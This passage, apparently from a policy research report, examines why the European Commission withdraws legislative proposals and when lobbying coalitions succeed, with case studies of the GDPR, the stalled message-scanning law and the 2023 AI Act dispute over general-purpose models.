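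The salience result is less certain than the results for age and timing. The estimated effect ranges from large to almost none, and newspapers may write more about proposals that are already making progress, so coverage may be partly a result of success. A salient proposal can also avoid withdrawal without being adopted. The 2018 proposal to end seasonal clock changes, which affects nearly everyone in the EU, had been neither adopted nor withdrawn seven years later.

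*Core state powers* here means economic governance, the budget, asylum and migration, which governments guard closely. Juncker's Commission, for example, withdrew a 2013 package on border controls after criticism mainly from the Council. Technology laws mostly fall outside this category. Governments might guard frontier AI in the same way if they came to see it as a national security issue, but the study did not test that.

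Euroscepticism is the share of people who tell pollsters that their country's EU membership is "a bad thing". The researchers interpret its effect as the Commission restraining itself when under public attack. The evidence is thinner than the narrow range suggests, because the variable has only one value a year for the whole EU, about a dozen in all. Anything else that changed over the same years could account for part of the effect.

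The odds of withdrawal are less than half as high for proposals that make new rules or change existing ones as for technical rewrites, such as merging a law and its amendments into one text. Proposals with more introductory paragraphs, the study's measure of complexity, are also less likely to be withdrawn, perhaps because the Commission has put more work into them. Ambitious technology laws always make or change rules and are usually long, so they start with a lower risk of withdrawal than the average proposal.

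In separate analyses of the second Barroso Commission and the Juncker Commission, age and timing raised the risk of withdrawal under both. Substance protected proposals only under Barroso, who was clearing out obsolete paperwork, and salience protected them only under Juncker. The data end before von der Leyen took office, so the findings on age and timing, which held under both earlier Commissions, are the safest to apply to hers.

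### When it pays the Commission to give up

The regression shows which proposals the Commission tends to drop. *The Early Warning System and policymaking in the European Union* (van Gruisen and Huysmans, 2020) offers a model of why it drops them. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal passes, *v* the value of the law to the Commission, and *c* the value of what the Commission gives up by continuing, including staff time and the other laws those staff could be working on. The expected gain is *p* × *v* − *c* from continuing and zero from withdrawing, so the Commission should withdraw when *p* × *v* is less than *c*.

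The Commission does not know *p*, because governments often hide their positions in the Council. The model's main idea is that national parliaments reveal some of this information early. Since December 2009 they have had eight weeks after receiving a proposal to object that it deals with something better left to member states. If enough object, they trigger a "yellow card" and the Commission must formally reconsider the proposal. Parliaments had triggered only three yellow cards by 2020, so many scholars considered the system unimportant.

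Van Gruisen and Huysmans tested whether single objections are informative by comparing them with governments' later behaviour on 372 proposals from 2010 to 2013. A government opposed the law 16% of the time when its parliament had objected, compared with about 3% when it had not. They counted abstentions and critical statements as opposition, so many of these governments did not vote no. The comparison omits proposals that the Commission withdrew, because these never reached a vote. This omission probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

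A few objections matter most when every government must agree. If each of 27 governments has a 97% chance of supporting a proposal, and they decide independently, the chance of unanimity is 0.97²⁷, or about 0.44. If three parliaments object, and each objection lowers that government's chance of support to 84%, the chance of unanimity falls to 0.97²⁴ × 0.84³, or about 0.29. A Commission that values the law at 10 and the burden of continuing at 4 would carry on in the first case, where the law's expected value is 4.4, and withdraw the proposal in the second, where it is 2.9.

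Most technology laws need only a qualified majority. Three objections would barely affect the chance of reaching that threshold, since a blocking minority takes at least four governments and usually more. But the Council prefers near-consensus. If it passed laws only when two or fewer governments opposed them, the same three objections would lower the chance of passage from about 95% to 89%.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that governments decide independently. They bargain in groups and follow the larger states, so one parliament's objection may be a sign of wider opposition. The calculation also applies the 3% and 16% figures to a proposal that needs unanimity, although the researchers estimated them for a typical directive that needs a qualified majority. It illustrates how the model works, but its percentages are not forecasts.

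The researchers then tested the model's predictions about the Commission on 424 proposals from the same years. The Commission withdrew proposals more often when more parliaments had objected and when the Council had to be unanimous, and less often when the proposal was important to the Commission. All three results fit the model, but the measure of importance was crude, because the researchers treated directives as more important than regulations. By that standard, the AI Liability Directive was more important to the Commission than the GDPR or the AI Act, which are both regulations.

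It is also unclear whether the objections influenced the Commission. Because the Commission announces withdrawals in batches, van Gruisen and Huysmans could not tell whether it reacted to parliaments early or gave up later, after the Council had resisted.

The Commission does not always withdraw a proposal after a yellow card. When parliaments raised one against Monti II, a proposed regulation on the right to strike, the Commission denied that it had overstepped its powers but withdrew the proposal because it expected too little support. When they raised one against a revision of the rules on workers posted abroad, the Commission continued with it. In the model, an objection lowers *p*, but the Commission will still continue if it values the law highly enough.

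### Uncertainty about the decisive votes

The Commission can also misjudge a proposal's chances at the start, or those chances can change later. *The imperfect agenda-setter* (Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge, 2017) studies proposals made between 1993 and 2009 under co-decision, now called the ordinary legislative procedure. It focuses on the *pivotal actor*, the government or member of Parliament whose support turns a minority into a majority. If fourteen governments support a law that needs fifteen, the least reluctant of the others is pivotal, and an election in that country can decide whether the law passes.

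Researchers found that the Commission withdrew more proposals when it was harder to predict whose support would be decisive. Elections and changes of procedure both created this uncertainty. In the 1990s, for instance, treaty changes gave Parliament a full say over proposals on which it had previously only been consulted, so a text written to satisfy governments now also needed a majority in Parliament. Treaty changes on that scale have become rare, so elections are the more relevant source of uncertainty for current proposals.

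The evidence on elections is mixed. Reh and colleagues did not find the same effect in their later data, but they used a different measure, which counted elections in every member state and gave larger countries more weight. The earlier study also covered actual withdrawals, while the later one covered announcements.

Ideological distance was also a weak predictor. The later study measured how far apart the pivotal governments and the median member of Parliament stood on a left–right scale, since a wider gap should make agreement harder. The estimated odds ratio was 4.64, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 25, so the data are compatible with no effect.

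This does not mean that disagreement is harmless, because the measure was a single gap for each year, applied to every proposal pending that year, and could not detect a dispute over one particular law. Governments also split over things other than left-right politics, such as the interests of their large companies in the patent dispute. A forecast for a technology law should therefore start from governments' positions on that law.

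### What the figures leave out

Many withdrawals only remove proposals that are no longer needed, so the 4.1% rate overstates how often the Commission abandons a law it once wanted. Some of the 15 entries it called obsolete in 2025 had already become law as part of another text, and one concerned an agreement with Afghanistan that the Taliban takeover had made irrelevant. But the Commission's labels are unreliable. It called one proposal obsolete because "no agreement was foreseeable", and listed another under "no foreseeable agreement" although many of its contents had moved into a separate treaty.

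A withdrawal can also make way for a new proposal. In 2025 the Commission dropped a stalled directive on returning migrants and promised a replacement the same year. For AI liability and patents, it said only that it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

The studies of withdrawal lists measure what the Commission announces, which it does not always carry out. It never completed eight of the withdrawals announced in the 2006–2018 data. At least two of the proposals it listed in February 2025 were back among its pending proposals that October: a regulation on airport slots, which it had called obsolete, and a 2008 directive against discrimination, which it had described as blocked, with further progress "unlikely". Being listed is therefore a strong warning but not a final decision, and the governments that tried to save the patent regulation had some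 reason to think they might succeed.

A larger problem is that the Commission chooses what to propose. In the model of van Gruisen and Huysmans, it makes a proposal only if *p* × *v* is at least as large as *c*, so laws it considers hopeless never enter the data. The 12% figure therefore covers proposals that the Commission once thought worth the effort, and is weak evidence about the chances of an ambitious idea that officials are still discussing.

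This selection also distorts comparisons between proposals. If the Commission proposes a contentious law only when it has sounded out governments or cares a great deal about the law, the contentious proposals in the data will have unusually good prospects in other respects, and controversy will seem to hurt a proposal's chances less than it does.

A falling number of withdrawals is also hard to interpret because the Commission chooses what to propose. *European Commission Work Programme 2027* (Deb and McManus, 2026) reports that the Commission planned 38 new initiatives for 2026 and 23 for 2027, with more emphasis on carrying out existing policy. Not all of these initiatives are laws. Still, if the Commission proposes fewer and politically safer laws, it will later have fewer to withdraw, even if Parliament and the Council are no more willing to pass ambitious ones.

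### Do the 2025 technology withdrawals fit?

The odds of withdrawal are almost five times as high in a new Commission's first year as in the middle of a term, and recent withdrawals fit this pattern. The 2025 work programme was the plan for the new Commission's first year, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), and withdrawals under the ordinary procedure fell from 25 in 2025 to seven in 2026.

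The three proposals differed greatly in age. If each had started with the 1% risk from the earlier example, the odds ratios for age and timing would give these estimates for February 2025.

| Proposal | Full years pending | Estimated risk of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Regulation | 8 | 85% |
| AI Liability Directive | 2 | 14% |
| Patent regulation | 1 | 8% |

The 1% starting point is an assumption, but the ranking doesn't depend on it. The estimates leave out press coverage and complexity. A new Commission usually withdraws proposals like ePrivacy, but not ones like the AI liability and patent proposals. Still, with dozens of recent proposals pending, it could be expected to drop a few.

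The model of costs and benefits helps assess the two younger proposals. The Commission can give up on a law because its chance of passing (*p*) has fallen or because the Commission values the law less (*v*). The official reason for dropping the patent regulation was a low *p*, but the evidence better fits a fall in *v* after the Commission turned to simplification.

A new Commission that turns against a type of regulation can also withdraw several similar proposals at once. The statistical models will underestimate this risk because they estimate each proposal's risk from its own features and the calendar, and have no variable for the Commission's priorities.

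The Commission kept two technology proposals, which supports this reading. In 2018 it proposed taxing the revenues of large digital companies, which requires unanimity in the Council. The proposal's age and the voting rule both made it more likely to be withdrawn than the patent regulation, but it was still on the pending list in October 2025. The digital euro proposal would have had about the same 8% risk as the patent regulation. The Commission continued to back it and by November 2026 was welcoming progress in the negotiations between Parliament and the Council.

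## When does lobbying defeat a proposal, and which coalitions win?

None of the features that predict withdrawal measures lobbying. Political scientists have studied lobbying separately, usually by recording what each organisation wanted in many disputes and checking who got it. They have not found that the side with more money usually wins. Opponents of a new law start with a large advantage in the United States and a much smaller one in the EU.

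A *lobbying coalition* here means all the organisations that press for the same outcome on a proposal, whether or not they coordinate, so a carmaker and an environmental charity can belong to the same coalition.

### The advantage of defending the status quo

The best American evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which draws on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington between 1999 and 2002. The researchers asked lobbyists to name the last federal issue they had worked on, which gave a random sample of 98 issues, weighted towards those that attracted the most lobbying. The issues ranged from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes, and the researchers followed each one for about four years.

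| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Defenders of existing policy kept it unchanged on 59% of the 98 issues studied. They need to win at only one of the many stages where a bill can fail, and they nearly always agree on what they want. Supporters of change often disagree among themselves, and on 22 of the issues, two or more groups campaigned for different changes and worked against each other.

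When policy did change, the change was significant in 27 of 40 cases. The researchers counted a change as significant if it had a large effect and gave its supporters most of what they wanted. American bills that survive are therefore often substantial, at least by that measure.

When a technology law is proposed, there are usually no rules yet, so the status quo favors the firms the law would regulate. Once the law is in force, it becomes the status quo, and its opponents have to campaign for change.

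### Why money predicts so little

Baumgartner and colleagues compared each organisation's success with its lobbying budget, campaign donations, membership, assets and number of former officials on staff. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The better-resourced side of an issue won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, or about as often as expected by chance. According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

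One reason is that when one side of an issue had large resources, the other side tended to have them too. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Defenders of the status quo had the advantage on seven of these and kept the existing policy on six. Supporters of change had the advantage on the other 12 and won some change on five, or 42%, almost the same as the 41% rate across the whole sample.

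Money therefore seems to protect existing policy better than it changes it. A regression gives a similar but less stark result. Moving a side from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised its chance of success within two years from 76% to 94% for defenders of existing policy, and from 17% to 32% for supporters of change. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for supporters of change.

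The president's position mattered more than money. Defenders of the status quo had an estimated 88% chance of success over two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% when it was. The raw counts are small but show a similar gap. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration wanted change, and on one of the 18 where it defended existing policy. Some of this gap may arise because presidents have little reason to spend effort on a hopeless bill.

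Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) objects to the findings on money, arguing that a small number of established groups still tend to get their way even though the total resources on each side can cancel out. Baumgartner and colleagues tested a similar claim using *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organisations. Having more of these organisations did not improve a side's results, partly because they opposed one another on 17 issues.

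A more serious limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that current policy already reflects earlier lobbying. In their example, banks had secured a central and profitable role in the student loan system years before, so they only had to prevent changes. A study of four years of disputes will find little influence by a group that won the main argument decades ago.

### When business loses in the EU

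*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) covers 70 proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. In interviews, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed the positions of 1,043 lobbying organisations on a scale from 0 to 100. On the same scale, they placed the final outcome and the *reversion point*, meaning what would happen if no law passed.

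An organisation's success score is the distance from its position to the reversion point, minus the distance from its position to the outcome. On one issue, a limit on tyre noise, tyre and car manufacturers wanted no tightening, which was also the reversion point, at 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100. The final law was at 75.

- The environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75, because the law brought policy much closer to what they wanted.
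- The manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75, because they would have preferred no law.

Across all the issues, 65% of citizen groups gained from the outcome and 12% lost, while 39% of businesses gained and 44% lost. Average scores show that businesses did better in some cases.

| Issues | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| High conflict between lobbying groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
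| Low conflict between lobbying groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament legislates jointly with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Business did best on issues that caused little conflict between lobbying groups and on those where Parliament could only give an opinion. Ambitious technology laws usually divide lobbying groups sharply and go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament can block a law. Business did worst under those two conditions.

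Despite these scores, business often won some weakening of laws it failed to prevent. A firm that wants no regulation loses points from any law, even a mild one. On the same scale, the median position was 70 for the Commission and 27 for business, and the median outcome was 50. The typical law was less strict than the Commission wanted and closer to the position of business than to that of citizen groups.

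The study also provides little evidence about lobbying that kills a proposal outright, because most of the proposals it covered passed. Of 125 proposals the Commission made in 2008, legislators had completed work on 108 by the time of the study, and only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn.

The researchers attribute the results to an alliance. The Commission wanted to produce legislation, most of which regulated markets, and citizen groups and Parliament supported it. Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, also stresses public institutions' role and concludes that business is no more influential than other interests. If this explanation is right, business should do better when the Commission itself wants fewer rules, as it has since late 2024. The data from 2008 to 2010 probably understate the current strength of business opposition.

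### Larger coalitions and more varied ones

Lobbying groups rarely act alone, and all members of a coalition get the same result. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen* ("The Power of Information"), therefore compared whole coalitions. She used software to estimate the positions of 2,696 interest groups from their written submissions on 56 Commission initiatives. For each initiative, she divided the groups into two coalitions by the direction they wanted the Commission's early draft to move. She counted a coalition as successful if the text then moved in that direction.

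Klüver measured information by the number of words each coalition submitted. When a coalition's share of the words rose from 25% to 50%, its members' chance of success rose by about 13 percentage points while the Commission was drafting the proposal, and by about 10 points during the later negotiations between Parliament and the Council. The amount a single group submitted made no measurable difference.

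This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study includes 2,696 groups, but members of a coalition win or lose together, so it really covers 56 contests. The later stage has only 42, because the study left out initiatives that had not become law by the end of 2010. Larger coalitions also usually write more words, and the model did not measure relative size separately, so part of the effect may come from having more members.

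Other studies offer little evidence that size alone helps a coalition win. Baumgartner and colleagues found only a weak link between the number of advocates on a side and its success, and that link could easily have arisen by chance. Dür and colleagues found that, if anything, groups with more allies did slightly worse, though this result did not hold in all their models.

In *Lobbying in the European Union*, Klüver (2013) extends the analysis of the same groups to citizen support and economic power. She concludes that both, like information, help when a coalition as a whole has them. LSE's *Book Review* (2013) notes that the method is limited to groups that took part in online consultations.

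A coalition's diversity can also affect its success. Wiebke Junk studied 50 issues in five European countries for *When Diversity Works* (2019) and found that coalitions of unlike interests did better on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but diversity did not bring the same benefit on obscure issues. In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), a study of several thousand bills in the US Congress, Geoffrey Lorenz found that committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters and their campaign donations made no clear difference.

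A coalition's variety probably helps because it gives officials information that its size does not. If 40 software companies support a bill, a legislator learns that it suits software companies. If a software company, a trade union and a parents' group all support it, the legislator can expect fewer complaints from voters and fewer organised opponents. But such different groups take time to agree, and they may agree only on a narrow position. On an issue that few people follow, building such a coalition may achieve little.

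The American cases show the value and the limits of such alliances. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on calls recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations, whose members made many long-distance calls. The companies paid for the campaign and the citizen groups gave it what one lobbyist called "a human face", but it still failed. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought over drug prices, joined forces to ask for more public money for AIDS drugs. They faced no organised opponents and got the money.

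Who opposes business may also matter. In the American sample, business won nine of its 11 disputes with labour unions. When business alone faced coalitions that combined citizen groups with unions or professional associations, it won nine of 16. These numbers are too small to be more than suggestive.

### Four ways lobbying can work

**Information.** Officials have to regulate products they know less about than the manufacturers do. Klüver notes that a member of the European Parliament typically had two policy advisers, a secretary and an intern to deal with all their legislation. A lobbyist who explains how a duty would work in practice saves them time and can also shape how they see the problem. This favours regulated firms most when nobody else has the relevant facts, so independent testing or research weakens their advantage.

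**Signals of voter support.** Members of Parliament and governments want to be re-elected, so they listen to groups that can speak for many voters. Citizen groups have an advantage here, which may explain why they do better when Parliament has full powers. Firms can gain the same advantage by recruiting popular allies, or by showing that a law would hurt customers and workers.

Opponents can defeat a proposal by delaying the decision, even if they can't persuade a majority. Lei (2023), in *Political factors affecting European Union legislative decision-making speed*, found that stronger conflict between stakeholders significantly lengthened EU lmaking. The combination of critical stakeholders and divided governments also lengthened it. Delay helps opponents in the EU because older proposals are more likely to be withdrawn. In the US Congress, even a short delay can defeat a bill because unfinished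 bills expire.

**Firms can threaten to move investment.** Private firms decide where to build offices and data centres, and governments want the jobs and tax revenue. As Dür and colleagues explain, this gives officials a reason to accommodate business. The threat is most credible when a law applies only to activities inside a territory. If the law covers every product sold there, a firm cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters, so it has to threaten to withhold the product and lose the sales. None of these studies isolates the effect of such threats. Officials may also soften a law because they expect firms to leave, even if no firm has threatened to, and lobbying records would not show this.

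### Why attention often hurts business, and when it does not

Firms have an advantage on obscure issues because they have staff to follow them and most other people do not. Attention brings in new participants, including citizen groups, journalists and legislators, and makes it politically riskier to side with a narrow interest. Dür and colleagues found that business had a positive average score of 7.7 on the 39 issues where no citizen group was active.

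Direct tests of media attention have produced weaker results than this reasoning suggests. Dür and colleagues found no link between press coverage and lobbying success. However, they tested for an effect common to all lobbying groups and did not report whether coverage affected business differently. They also selected most of their proposals because at least two leading newspapers had mentioned them, so the sample contains few truly obscure ones. They found that business loses ground as disputes become more heated, but conflict between groups is different from press attention, even though the two often occur together.

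In the American sample, policy changed on about a third of the issues with low or moderate attention and on 56% of those with high or very high attention. The researchers could not rule out that this difference was due to chance, and issues may have drawn attention because change already looked likely. The pattern fits the withdrawal statistics, in which salient EU proposals were somewhat less likely to be withdrawn.

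Attention does not hurt business in every case. In three situations it may have little effect or even help:

- **Business wants the popular outcome, or has a powerful sponsor.** Normal trade relations with China and a prescription drug benefit for older Americans were among the most prominent issues in the American study. Large business coalitions supported both, as did the president of the day, and both passed.
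- **Attention mobilises both sides.** The fight over trade with China brought in party leaders, former presidents and hundreds of organisations. Once everybody has joined, attention no longer favours either side.
- **Attention fades before officials settle the details.** A law may pass during a scandal and leave its technical standards to an agency. Few voters follow that stage, and firms regain their advantage in staff and expertise.

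The last situation is a particular risk for laws with long preparation periods. Public pressure can get a law adopted, but it has to last, or return, if legislators reopen the law's duties before they apply.

### Does it help when industry is divided?

Businesses often disagree about a proposed law, because a law that burdens one company may help its competitor, supplier or customer. Baumgartner and colleagues found business interests on opposing sides of most of the issues they studied. When businesses are divided, legislators get technical advice from more than one source, and opponents find it harder to claim that the law would damage the whole economy.

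Divisions between industries can help a strong rule pass. In the late 1990s, the US environment agency considered cutting the sulphur in petrol. Oil refiners objected to the cost of new equipment. Car manufacturers sided with environmentalists because the refiners would bear that cost, and because cleaner fuel would reduce emissions more than redesigning engines would. A new report also supported the change. With the carmakers' help, the agency cut the permitted sulphur by 90%, and the next administration extended the rules to diesel.

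The EU's patent licensing proposal had similar support from carmakers and other manufacturers, but the Commission withdrew it. A divided industry therefore does not guarantee adoption, because two strong coalitions can block each other, especially when large companies in different countries win their own governments' support.

The statistical evidence on whether unity helps business is thin. Dür and colleagues separately analyzed issues on which business was fairly united and issues on which it was divided. Business scored about 29 points below citizen groups when united and about 21 points below when divided, but the gap between the two estimates is small enough to be chance. Unity may be a response to danger, since companies with different interests tend to join forces only against a law that threatens them all. Similarly, Baumgartner and colleagues cite research by Mark Smith on the US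 Chamber of Commerce, which found that issues that unite all of business also tend to unite consumers, environmentalists and unions against it.

Neither study measured whether division among companies leads to a weaker law. A company may support regulation because it already meets the proposed standard, and it would then stop supporting it if someone proposed a stricter one. A law with such support could pass more easily but change less. The sulphur rule avoided this problem because the carmakers gained more from a stricter limit. It therefore matters whether the companies that support a law would still support its most demanding duties.

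### What the studies cannot see

The most successful lobbying may prevent a proposal from being written, and studies that start from a written proposal miss it. Dür and colleagues start when the Commission publishes its proposal. Klüver starts earlier, with the Commission's first draft, and finds no systematic difference between the success of companies and citizen groups at that stage, but she misses ideas that officials dropped before consulting anyone. The American researchers partly avoided the problem by asking lobbyists what they were working on. This brought in many issues that legislators had ignored, but not issues that no organisation had raised.

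Success is also different from influence. A citizen group that wants what the Commission had already decided to do will score well even if its lobbying has no effect. Conversely, a company that turns a very strict law into a moderately strict one has had influence, but its score will be negative if it wanted no law at all.

Groups also choose which bills to fight, and this can reverse the apparent effect of lobbying. Suppose that 100 bills each have a 20% chance of passing, and companies spend little on lobbying against them because they feel safe. Their lobbying cuts the chance to 15%. Another 100 bills each have an 80% chance, so companies spend ten times as much and cut it to 60%. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that 60 of the heavily lobbied bills passed and only 15 of the others. Lobbying will seem to help bills pass, although it stopped 20 of the heavily lobbied bills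 and five of the others.

The same problem affects coalitions, because groups join them partly to gain influence. *Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows*, an analysis of 72 EU policies, treats the need for influence as one of the main reasons coalitions form. A varied coalition may therefore form because experienced lobbyists expect a close contest, or because a bill is already broadly acceptable.

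### Lobbying on AI

Recent research on AI lobbying deals more with what companies tell officials than with whether they win. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal consultations and proposed rules about AI. The researchers used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

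In comments of the same length, universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. This does not fit the idea that AI companies dominate these consultations by flooding officials with technical evidence. It also casts doubt on word counts as a measure of information, since comments of equal length can differ greatly in how many sources they cite.

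The study did not measure whose comments changed the rules, and the research it reviews is divided on that. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love's study of 854 US rules from 2017 to 2023 found that in about two-thirds of their references to comments, agencies reported no change to the binding text. Citations also leave out a developer's unsourced claims about its own models and what it tells officials in private meetings. For frontier AI, that may be the information officials most need.

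In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, estimated that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. They added up the annual budgets that technology companies and their associations declare in the EU's Transparency Register.

The organisations report these amounts themselves and do not break them down by law. The total therefore covers data protection, competition, telecoms and many other subjects as well as AI. It also leaves out lobbying of national governments, which companies can use to build a blocking minority in the Council. The figure shows that the industry considers EU law important, but spending is only weakly linked to results, so the total is a poor predictor of what will happen to any one proposal.

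### Predictors to test on technology laws

The following predictors can be checked against individual laws. The ratings refer to evidence from lobbying research, most of which predates modern AI.

| Predictor | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the executive, or the Commission in the EU, actively supports the law | Adoption more likely | Strong in the US, moderate in the EU |
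| The law would replace an existing policy that organised groups defend | Adoption less likely | Strong in the US, weaker in the EU |
| Supporters include unlike interests, and the issue is prominent | Adoption more likely | Moderate |
| Supporters supply a larger share of the information than opponents | Text moves their way | Moderate, mainly from one EU dataset |
| Stakeholders are in conflict and governments are divided | Longer delay | Moderate |
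| Opponents have far more money | Adoption somewhat less likely | Moderate, but large imbalances are rare |
| Large companies support the law's most demanding duties | Adoption more likely, with less dilution | Weak, mostly from single cases |
| The press covers the issue heavily | Business opposition less effective | Mixed |
| Companies can credibly threaten to move investment | More dilution | Plausible but largely untested |

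## Why did the EU's data protection and AI laws pass while its message-scanning law stalled for years?

The EU took a little over four years to pass the GDPR, its main data protection law, from January 2012 to April 2016. The AI Act took about three, from April 2021 to May 2024. The Commission proposed the message-scanning law, a regulation against child sexual abuse online, in May 2022, and in early December 2026 Parliament and the Council were still arguing over the main duty it would impose.

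Judging by lobbying research, the message-scanning law should have had good prospects. The Commission backed it, newspapers covered it heavily, and nobody opposed its aim of fighting child abuse. Businesses opposed the data protection and AI laws much more strongly.

### The GDPR: one rule in place of many

The GDPR replaced a 1995 data protection directive, under which a company that sold across the EU had to follow each country's own version of the rules. The Commission estimated that a single law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year. The Commission also proposed stronger rights for individuals and fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover.

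Members of the European Parliament proposed thousands of changes to the GDPR. In March 2013 the rapporteur, the German Green Jan Philipp Albrecht, published a draft report with 3,133 amendments on 1,347 pages. According to *EU data privacy law gets a whopping 3133 amendments* (Horten, 2013), that was almost four times as many as an earlier package of telecoms laws had attracted. The total eventually reached 3,998. Even dentists lobbied on the GDPR, and Bits of Freedom's *The lobby-tomy 3* (2016) describes it as the most lobbied EU law up to that time. The report draws on documents that the Dutch campaign group obtained from its government.

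The number of amendments proposed to a law mostly reflects how many interests the law affects, so a large number is weak evidence that the law is in danger. Members of the European Parliament proposed more than 3,000 amendments to the AI Act, and it still passed.

Companies were divided over the GDPR. In *Choosing lobbying sides*, Atikcan and Chalmers found that a firm's main line of business mattered most in which side it took. Finance and retail firms faced particular costs and tended to lobby against the law, but according to the paper, a larger and more varied group of firms outmatched them. By contrast, in *The four year battle for the protection of your data*, the digital rights network EDRi describes a victory "against all odds" over the largest multinationals.

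Both accounts can be right, because a company could prefer one EU law to a different law in each country and still lobby to weaken the rules on consent. If the proposal had failed, the national laws would have stayed in force, so companies had more reason to seek changes to it than to block it. That incentive does not guarantee adoption. The Commission withdrew the ePrivacy proposal, which would also have replaced national laws implementing an older directive.

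### Did Snowden save the GDPR?

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, gave journalists documents about mass surveillance, some of which used data held by large technology companies. Political scientists call a sudden, widely reported event like this a *focusing event* because it draws attention to a problem that legislators might otherwise have left to specialists.

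Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that corporations were shaping the regulation's text before Snowden's disclosures and lost power once privacy became a prominent issue. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European Data-Driven Economy*, reach a similar conclusion using discourse network analysis, which maps which participants in a debate take the same positions and how those groupings change. They find that the disclosures changed both the arguments and the coalitions, and kept legislators from weakening the law.

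The history of one clause supports them. An early Commission draft restricted companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign authorities. The Commission dropped the restriction before publishing the proposal, after American officials objected. Parliament restored it in October 2013, four months after the first disclosures, and a weaker version is now Article 48 of the GDPR. The maximum fine also rose, from the 2% of turnover the Commission had proposed to 4% in the final law. Parliament had asked for 5%.

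However, this is evidence that Snowden kept the law from being diluted. The case that he got it adopted is much weaker, because companies and privacy groups both had reasons to replace the 1995 directive. Laurer and Seidl also trace the law's origins to data protection advocates inside the Commission, whose position earlier EU rules had strengthened. Campaigners at EDRi credit Albrecht and his team as well as Snowden.

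The timing also makes it harder to explain the data protection law's passage by public attention. Parliament approved its position in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, just before the European elections, so that the next Parliament would not have to start again. The governments did not agree on theirs until June 2015, two years after the Snowden disclosures. National leaders had called only for "timely" adoption, as part of a plan to complete the EU's digital market by 2015. If public attention mattered throughout, something must have renewed it. The EU's highest court probably helped with a series of privacy rulings. One ruling in October 2015, in a case that grew out of the disclosures, struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States.

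A later scandal shows that a focusing event does not always save a law. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Council was already considering the ePrivacy proposal's limits on online tracking, but governments took almost three more years to agree on a position.

### The AI Act: the dispute of late 2023

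The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use. For example, it set requirements for software that sorts job applications, but it had no specific rules for *general-purpose models*, which one developer trains and many others adapt for different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, EU governments adopted a position that left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for the Commission to settle afterwards.

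Parliament had time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, to make developers of the kind of model behind ChatGPT assess and reduce risks, register their models and disclose copyrighted training material. By drawing attention to these models, ChatGPT made the law broader, but it also created the dispute that nearly stopped the law.

By October 2023 Spain, which held the Council presidency, was close to a deal on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for the most powerful. At a meeting on 10 November, officials from France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for the models, and Parliament's team walked out.

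The three governments argued that risk arises when somebody uses a model, so the law should regulate uses, not the technology itself. They also feared that strict rules would hold back European developers. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg lobbied against the duties, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. In a joint paper, the governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first.

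Parliament's negotiators replied that a small company building on someone else's model cannot test or repair it, so if the developer had no duties, the cost of compliance would fall on its customers. An association of small European technology firms supported binding rules for that reason. A week after the walkout, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, argued that the episode showed why Europe could not rely on voluntary promises.

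| Issue | France, Germany and Italy | Parliament | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Codes of conduct and a model card | Binding duties to reduce risk, register and disclose | Binding but lighter: documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| The most powerful models | No extra duties | Binding tests and risk controls | Binding tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
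| Penalties | None at first | Fines | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

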